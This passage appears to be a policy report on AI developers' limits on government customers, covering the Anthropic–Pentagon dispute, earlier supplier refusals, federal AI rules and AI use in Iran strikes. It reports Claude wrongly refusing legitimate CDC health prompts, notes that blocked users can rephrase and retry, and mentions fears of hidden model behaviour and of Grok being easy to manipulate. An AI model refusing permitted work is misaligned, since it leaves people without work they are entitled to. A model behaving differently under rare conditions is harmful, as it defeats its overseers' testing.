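Downloadable models also weaken the limits on models that developers serve themselves. According to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models, including some open-source ones, could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. If that is correct, withdrawing the model inconvenienced its legitimate users but left the dangerous capability available elsewhere.

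### What trained refusals add

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals work even on a network the developer cannot see. They take effect immediately and do not depend on anyone reporting a breach. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic had disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of broader principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

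Refusals work best when the problem is visible in the request. A model can recognise a question about how to make a nerve agent, but, like a classifier, it may not be able to determine whether an officer will approve the strike it is helping to plan. This helps explain why Anthropic relied on a contract for its two restrictions, even though it trains Claude to refuse other requests. A refusal on a classified network also doesn't alert the developer, so the user can rephrase the request and try again.

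Refusals can also block legitimate work, as when the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. A public health scientist preparing for an epidemic may need to know what makes a virus more contagious, but someone planning an attack might ask the same question, and a model that serves the general public usually cannot check who is asking.

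The repair took some time. Lin cites emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began in December 2025, in which Anthropic still described the problem as "almost resolved".

A customer can reasonably worry about refusals even when the developer means well. Refusals during an outbreak or a battle cause delays, and the user may not know in advance which requests the model will refuse. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

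The CDC's trouble does not show that Claude was generally unreliable for health work. An anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is in the same government department as the CDC, told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful AI tool available there and had "no substitute" for serious scientific work. This is one person's opinion, but the employee was describing daily use.

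Developers can reduce the problem by training a separate version for a trusted customer. Claude Gov, for example, handles classified material that the commercial model may refuse. But removing a refusal also removes a limit that would have worked without the developer's supervision.

### Control looks like a threat

A developer that cannot enforce limits on a government's use of its model has to trust the government to follow them. But if the developer can enforce them, the government may see that power as a threat to its operations.

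Thayer sides with the customer, arguing that such power is an operational risk even if the developer intends no sabotage. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might, in Axios' words, "pull the plug at any time" (*Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026), but Anthropic had no way to shut off Claude Gov. Anthropic had even proposed contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations.

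Even after Anthropic gave up control, the Pentagon still feared secret changes to Claude, such as the undisclosed guardrails that Lawfare mentions. Testing can find refusals that ordinary prompts trigger, but is less able to rule out behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. It did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering, and its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company.

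OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon does not object to a developer's technical control in itself. OpenAI claims far more control over its deployment than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon did not expect the company to use its safeguards to block anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

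That expectation could prove wrong if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked an urgent task that Pentagon lawyers considered lawful. OpenAI would then have to either remove the block, in effect letting those lawyers decide what its red line prohibited, or keep it and exercise the kind of veto that Hegseth told Anthropic no supplier would ever hold.

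## When has a developer held a limit against a state customer?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each refused a service to a state customer or withdrawn one. They mostly gave up small amounts of business, and the customers generally had other suppliers. If one of OpenAI's classifiers ever blocks a task the Pentagon considers urgent, the outcome will depend partly on whether OpenAI or the Pentagon can more easily do without the other.

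### The bargaining calculation

If talks fail because a developer refuses a term, the developer loses the customer's payments, and may lose other business if the customer can punish it. The customer loses the model until it can install a replacement. The side that would lose less, or could replace the other sooner, can hold out longer.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a government contract matters to a developer's finances, but Anthropic disclosed enough figures to show that it could easily afford to lose its agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $14 billion. At that rate, the company took in $100 million in less than three days. It had also just raised $30 billion from investors,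 and more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. Its executives estimated the possible losses in sworn statements filed with its lawsuit, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists most of the figures. The percentages below are rough because they compare several kinds of revenue with the February run rate.

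| Business at risk | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year | 1.1% |
| All expected public sector business in 2026 | more than $500 million a year | 3.6% |
| The whole company, if many customers left | "multiple billions" in 2026 | at least 14%, taking this as $2 billion or more |

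Before the deadline, Anthropic could not know whether Hegseth would carry out his threat or whether a court would stop him. But even a 5% chance of losing $2 billion has an expected cost of $100 million, the most the agreement could pay in a year. The threat could therefore put pressure on Anthropic even if its lawyers thought it was probably illegal.

The estimates varied so widely because nobody knew how customers would interpret the ban. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the declaration of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, whose team modelled two interpretations. If customers thought the ban covered only Claude's use in Pentagon work, Anthropic would risk hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. If they thought they could lose their federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence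 contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon. Rao also said a major investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

Some customers reacted within days. According to The Standard, the dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. A partner that had been expected to bring in more than $100 million replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These sums total about $300 million, more than the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Some of that business may only have been delayed, though, and Anthropic had good reason to emphasise its losses when asking a court for urgent help.

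Anthropic's reliance on investors also made it vulnerable. Rao said that Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion in its entire history but had raised more than $60 billion from outside investors. A company in that position has to keep persuading investors that it will grow. If customers leave, investors may hesitate, and a shortage of money for new models could then drive away more customers.

The market as a whole did not react as badly as Anthropic feared. Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that businesses would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. Yet Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on 3 March that the company's revenue run rate had passed $19 billion, and Quartz later put it above $30 billion. This growth does not prove that the threat was empty, because the Bloomberg figure came too early to show much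 effect from the ban, and Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March.

If her August ruling stands, the next supplier in Anthropic's position would also lose less by refusing. The loss would be closer to Rao's narrow estimate, which could still exceed the value of the original contract.

### What the Pentagon stood to lose

The Pentagon also had a lot to lose in the short term, because Claude was the only large AI model on its classified systems. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) says Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model.

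Anthropic did not use the Pentagon's dependence on its software to push for its terms, and it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. That was the responsible choice, because suddenly losing software during a war could lead to deaths. But it also let the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms without expecting an immediate interruption in service.

The Pentagon then had about seven months to replace Claude. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals were calling small defence AI companies by April. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August.

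Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one that refuses a term, so the next developer to refuse will probably have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to identify objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied machine-learning software for it. After the work became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

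On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons, a ban it dropped in 2025.

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. That would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion. Losing thousands of skilled employees, or being unable to hire new ones, could easily have cost more.

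After Google's refusal, the Pentagon continued using AI to analyse drone video under Project Maven, working with other companies, including Palantir. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, on which the military later used Claude. Google's withdrawal was also incomplete, since The Intercept reported in 2019 that another contractor would keep using Google's ordinary cloud computing for the project.

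The Pentagon did not try to damage Google's other business. In December 2022, it included Google among four companies sharing a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google's decision is good evidence that staff can make a company give up a contract, but little evidence of how a company would behave if the government threatened its other customers. The decision also differs from Anthropic's refusal because Google had no written ban on military work when it accepted the project, and created the limit after its staff objected.

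### Amazon and police face recognition

Amazon's Rekognition service can compare a face in a photograph with those in a database. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used it to search several hundred thousand booking photographs for possible matches with suspects.

Campaigners and employees spent two years trying to stop these sales. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the group had set the threshold for a match too low for police work. That year employees asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop selling the service to police. Amazon kept selling it, and in 2019 its shareholders rejected a proposal to halt sales to governments.

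On 10 June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition technology. Two days earlier, IBM had said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

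The pause cost Amazon little revenue. The Washington Post had reported in 2019 that the Oregon sheriff's office paid about $7 a month for its searches. Because Amazon also sells to the general public, bad publicity could hurt it far more than losing such customers. A sheriff's office has no power to threaten Amazon's other business.

The sheriff's office stopped using Rekognition, but police elsewhere could still buy face recognition from specialised companies. One of them, Clearview AI, said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its service in the year to January 2020, and by 2021 it claimed more than 3,100 such agencies as customers. Amazon's pause probably explains little of that growth, because Clearview had a much larger collection of photographs and was already expanding. But the figures show that police did not depend on Amazon for the technology.

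The pause was also narrower than it first sounded. Amazon let organisations keep using the service to find missing children and trafficking victims. In 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a Rekognition project, Amazon described the pause as covering face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. Rekognition can also detect objects such as weapons in images, which the FBI could use it for without breaching the pause.

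### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case is closer to Anthropic's because Microsoft enforced a limit already in its terms of service, which prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered another review.

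Microsoft reviewed its own business records, including accounts, emails and contracts, rather than the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. A cloud provider can therefore confirm some kinds of misuse without reading a customer's files, but Microsoft looked in the right place only after journalists told it where.

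By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. Sources told The Guardian that it had done so within days of the August article and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision would not harm the military's capabilities. The surveillance therefore probably continued, although losing Microsoft's AI services may have made it harder for a while.

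Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli government, including cybersecurity services. Ending selected services was easier than ending the whole relationship, and Israel had much less power over an American company than the Pentagon has. Employees had protested for months, and Microsoft had fired some of them. Their influence on the decision is hard to judge, but Microsoft acted only after the August report made a specific accusation that the company could check.

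### What strengthens or weakens a developer

Having a model with no equal helps a developer, but only until a competitor matches it. The clearest sign of this is the government's interest in Mythos. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, news reports indicated that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model less than two months after Trump had banned Anthropic's products. Anthropic also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The government had a reason to keep talking to Anthropic because it could not readily get this capability elsewhere, but the Pentagon still did not accept the two restrictions.

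Staff protest works best when a company needs the protesters more than the contract. Google's employees succeeded when the contract was small. Amazon's employees failed in 2018 but got much of what they wanted two years later, when public anger was also a factor. In March 2026, OpenAI faced a backlash from employees and the public, which Scientific American credits for the surveillance limits the company added. The employees got better wording in the contract but did not stop it.

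In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic, arguing that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about AI. Lin cited the brief as evidence that the measures could deter speech. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case, in a personal capacity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists other supporters there, including 149 former judges, retired senior military officers and Catholic theologians. Anthropic did not win the Washington case despite this support.

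Public support can bring in customers directly. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US ranking on 28 February, the day after the break, and LightSource reports that the dispute had helped Anthropic's brand with consumers. But free downloads do not make up for losing a defence contractor that spends millions of dollars a year. Customers that depend on government contracts are the most likely to leave after a government threat, whatever they think of the developer's principles.

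Having many other customers is therefore more useful if they don't depend on the same government. A company that gets 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon and 60% from banks and hospitals can usually refuse a term. It would be in a much weaker position if that 60% came from Pentagon contractors.

A developer has less bargaining power when rivals are ready to supply a model, because the customer can replace the developer's model sooner. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's agreement soon proved him right. If every capable developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own. But companies that agreed among themselves to refuse a customer's terms could face an antitrust case, and any one of them could win the contract by accepting those terms.

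Security clearances can help or hurt a developer that holds a limit against a state customer. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities and, from June 2025, approval to run Claude on government cloud systems for sensitive unclassified work. Such approvals take time to get, so they protect an established supplier from new competitors. But the government can withdraw them, and a company that has spent 18 months on vetting would lose the benefit of that work. The protection also disappeared once the Pentagon decided to bring several rivals onto its classified network.

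Export permits give a government power over sales unrelated to its own contracts, and a company that sells worldwide has to consider this when refusing that government. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of this power, although there is no good evidence that the order was punishment for the contract dispute.

In the three older cases, no customer seriously threatened the supplier's other revenue, so the companies could refuse at little cost. Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence that a developer can hold a limit under such pressure, but it is only one case, and the company was unusually rich and growing fast.

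### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, the government reportedly asked two developers for more restraint. Faisal (2026) relays a New York Times report of 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it. According to the Financial Times, the NSA was worried about unpublished results from the two companies suggesting that AI might threaten current encryption sooner than expected.

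The companies replied in a joint public statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had already told the government about the weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

It is unclear whether this was a refusal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime", while *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the accounts of its request. The companies may have rejected a pause, negotiated a milder version, or never received a request as firm as the newspapers described. They accepted at least part of what the NSA reportedly wanted, since restricting access to the findings limits who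 can build on them.

Competition between laboratories gave the Pentagon an alternative when it wanted fewer limits on Claude, but the same competition would make research harder for the NSA to stop. If two companies paused, a third could still make the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research partly because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

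The NSA also needs the companies to keep reporting what they find. If it punished them for refusing a pause, it might learn about the next weakness later, or from someone else. That gives the companies some bargaining power, even though the government controls their clearances and exports.

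## Do governments follow their own rules on AI?

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" of its AI depends partly on rules the government writes for itself. In the United States, civilian agencies publish enough for outsiders to find many gaps in compliance, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies publish much less.

### The Pentagon's principles of 2020

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for the ethical use of AI (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). The principles make personnel responsible for the AI they use and require them to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Staff must try to minimise unintended bias and be able to audit how a system works. Each system needs a defined use, tests for that use, and a way for people to switch it off if it misbehaves.

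The Pentagon's AI office turns the principles into policy, tools and training. The principles have no formal waiver process, but officials would rarely need one because they can nearly always argue that the judgment in a particular case was "appropriate".

The defence secretary can also reinterpret the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers a speech in which Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to centre on truthful models that the department uses securely and lawfully. He did not repeal the principles. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a Senate bill introduced in June, would require AI in weapons to follow the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and would make the Pentagon publish any revision 30 days before it took effect.

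### The national security framework of 2024

The Biden administration wrote much more specific rules for AI in national security systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned nine uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to make the final decision on an asylum claim, or to remove human involvement from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

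Some of the bans added little to existing law. For instance, one prohibited "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race or religion, which was already illegal.

The framework also required tests, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time if the officer found in writing that compliance would increase certain risks, obstruct critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer could not waive the nine bans. The officer had to report each waiver to the White House within three days, but the public would learn only the yearly totals. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend the framework.

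President Trump replaced the system on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum forbids using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. It gave officials until 3 September to write a replacement governance policy.

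Trump justified the new national security memorandum on AI by saying that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stronger oversight of government AI, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum contains nothing like the old list of prohibited uses and required precautions.

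If a company had signed an "any lawful use" contract in March because the framework banned untested casualty estimates, it would have lost that reassurance in June.

### The 2025 rules for high-impact uses

Civilian agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the executive branch for the president. The memorandum replaced one the Biden administration issued the previous year but kept much of its structure. A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

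Agencies must take seven precautions for high-impact uses of AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to comment. They had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance and had to stop any use that fell short.

The precautions have several exceptions. The memorandum excludes national security systems, and its high-impact rules do not apply to intelligence agencies. It also exempts small, temporary pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. That officer can waive a precaution after a written risk assessment, but must tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year.

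An agency can more easily decide that a use is not high-impact. If the use is in a category presumed high-impact under the memorandum, an official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, who has to show it to OMB only on request. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision, as it must for each waiver.

OMB can demand evidence of compliance, but the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. Impact assessments must have an independent reviewer, but that reviewer works for the same agency, although not on the system being assessed.

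### What the inventories show

Federal agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about precautions. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether an agency skipped a test or did not report it.

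The researchers could match about 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had considered risky under Biden's rules, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

One of these downgraded uses helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. An agent who reads the tips at the top of the list may well make an independent judgment about them. But if nobody reaches the tips at the bottom, the model's ranking has in effect determined that the FBI will ignore them. Knowing that a human makes the decisions therefore tells us little about how much the model affects the outcome.

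FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that agencies had classified another 110 uses as not high-impact, even though they fell into categories presumed to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden policies, told the outlet that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

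When the April deadline arrived, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. According to its *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four from operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which exempted them from the rules.

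Waivers were rare, but this is poor evidence of compliance, because an agency can reclassify the use or miss the deadline instead. The Energy Department had a waiver for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but apparently did not need it, because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact.

Law enforcement agencies were among the slowest to comply. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before finishing the impact assessment. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, did not publish an updated inventory until July, though a long partial government shutdown had limited its operations before the deadline. The department also removed some high-impact labels in July, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions. The FBI had nine high-impact uses without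 completed assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Other parts of the Justice Department said their assessments were in progress.

### Auditors and cuts to oversight

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits agencies for Congress. In a December 2023 review, it found that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the federal AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

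More recent audits show why an agency's own AI inventory may be unreliable. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had reported no high-impact uses, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it had not consistently disclosed its AI (Collins, 2026, *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*). In September the SBA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, called for a governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

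That month, the Treasury's tax inspector general found inconsistent records of how the Internal Revenue Service checks data quality in its high-impact models. In *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, Cohn (2026) reports that the agency has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. These audits mostly found missing records and procedures rather than harm to people. But if a model wrongly selected a taxpayer for an audit, the taxpayer would need those records to show what went wrong.

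The Pentagon has weakened some of its own checks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46. The office oversees realistic weapons testing and is independent of the armed services that buy the weapons. Hegseth said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. News reports that spring also said the Pentagon was moving to close its offices for reducing civilian deaths, including a centre that Congress had established in law.

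### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Court filings in June showed that a government version of xAI's Grok had run inside Maven. The head of the Pentagon's AI office said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

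Claude's exact role is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the model suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times says the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates that day, and that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. All three accounts could be partly right if Claude ranked targets that officers or other software had already listed.

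The military reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Even at that pace, 100 officers working 12 hours each could have spent more than an hour reviewing each target, and planners had probably studied many of the sites before the war. The 2020 principles require "appropriate" judgment but set no minimum time or number of reviewers, so the pace does not show whether the military complied.

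The 2024 framework was still in force during these strikes, and compliance with its rule on casualty estimates was easier to check. The rule required the Pentagon to have proof of rigorous testing if the military used Maven to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. Public accounts of the campaign do not show whether the military used Maven this way or what tests the system had passed.

#### The Minab school strike

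On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 100 children to more than 170 people, most of them students. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The best-supported explanation is that the military used old information. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed by Futurism, officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others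 missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other.

The reason the building was a target is less clear. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area and did not know whether officials had confused the two.

None of these accounts establishes that AI contributed to the mistake. Investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, but officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error" regardless of what the investigators found. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also cites the newspaper to note that the military did not necessarily use the Claude-powered version of Maven for this strike.

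In a remark quoted by Amnesty International USA, Dario Amodei said that the strike did not violate Anthropic's restrictions whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". He is probably right about the contract, but his answer shows how little the ban on autonomous warfare covered. If Claude had ranked the school as an important target because of an old database entry, and an officer had approved the strike, the strike would still have complied with the ban. "Human error" could likewise mean that a person failed to catch a model's mistake.

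Human Rights Watch argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Trump said the strike was not "on purpose" and referred questions to Hegseth. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel budget until he released the investigation.

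The Pentagon's principle that staff should be able to audit AI systems ought to help investigators find out whether a model was involved, but it does not require the Pentagon to share their findings with anyone else.

### The adoption of Grok

xAI launched "Grok for Government" in July 2025, days after its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In September the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency until March 2027. Josh Gruenbaum, the official in charge of the purchase, said in an announcement by GSA (2025) that wide access to advanced models was "essential" to efficient government and to winning the AI race.

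More than 30 advocacy groups asked the Office of Management and Budget to stop federal use of Grok, arguing that it conflicted with the administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI. A General Services Administration official replied that the agency was "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks" and had tried to find the cause of the problems, according to Datamation's *Musk’s Grok AI Lands US Government Deal*.

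Officials inside the government were worried too. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* summarises a newspaper report that GSA staff had found Grok too compliant and easy to manipulate before the Pentagon approved it for classified work. In a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited concerns at the National Security Agency, which had conducted a classified review (Warren, 2026).

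The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that GSA kept Grok off its own platform, USAi, largely because of safety concerns. Yet officials were told to display xAI's logo there, and other agencies could still buy the chatbot through GSA's agreement.

It is hard to show that any of this broke a rule. OMB's precautions apply to particular uses of AI, so an agency could buy Grok for drafting emails without completing an impact assessment. Those precautions do not cover national security systems, and the 2024 framework required testing only for certain uses. Officials with the authority to accept a risk could go ahead despite the warnings.

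GSA dropped Anthropic's models from USAi although nobody had announced a safety problem with them, while the Pentagon approved Grok despite safety warnings. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave it a practical reason to approve Grok, but xAI's willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms seems to have mattered more than safety reviewers' concerns.

### Britain's register of algorithms

Britain has tried to make officials disclose a wider range of systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires an entry in a public register for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. "Significantly influence" is a broader test than OMB's "principal basis" because it can cover a model that only advises an official. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, with exemptions for matters such as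 national security.

In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since doing so became compulsory. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. Departments then began adding entries, but in January 2025 a parliamentary committee counted only 33 in the whole register. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 government bodies that responded had already deployed AI. Some of their systems may have fallen outside the standard, so the exact number of missing entries cannot be calculated from these figures.

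A fraud detection model at the Department for Work and Pensions shows why a register matters. The model flagged possible fraud in requests for advance welfare payments, and an internal analysis found that it selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others. The public learned of this finding through a freedom of information request. The department replied that a human always made the final decision. Under the American rules, an agency could cite that human review to argue that the model was not high-impact. The British definition makes that argument harder, but no department faced a penalty for leaving the register empty.

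## Do laboratories keep the safety promises they make?

Like the British departments, a laboratory that breaks a voluntary promise usually risks little more than criticism. It may break one even without government pressure, for example by releasing a product before the safety report is ready or by giving scarce computing power to a team that earns money. Laboratories have mostly produced the documents they promised, though sometimes late. It is harder to tell whether they have kept their promises about security and resources.

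### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used their 30 yes-or-no indicators to score all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

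Small differences between companies' scores mean little. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, for example, comes from a single indicator. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of decisions and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues. About half the answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The study also gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit 17%.) They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

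The highest average, 92%, was for helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Companies without models that generate audio or images got these points automatically, but the eight with such models still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do. They would probably have done this without a pledge because it helps sell the models, so a high score does not show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

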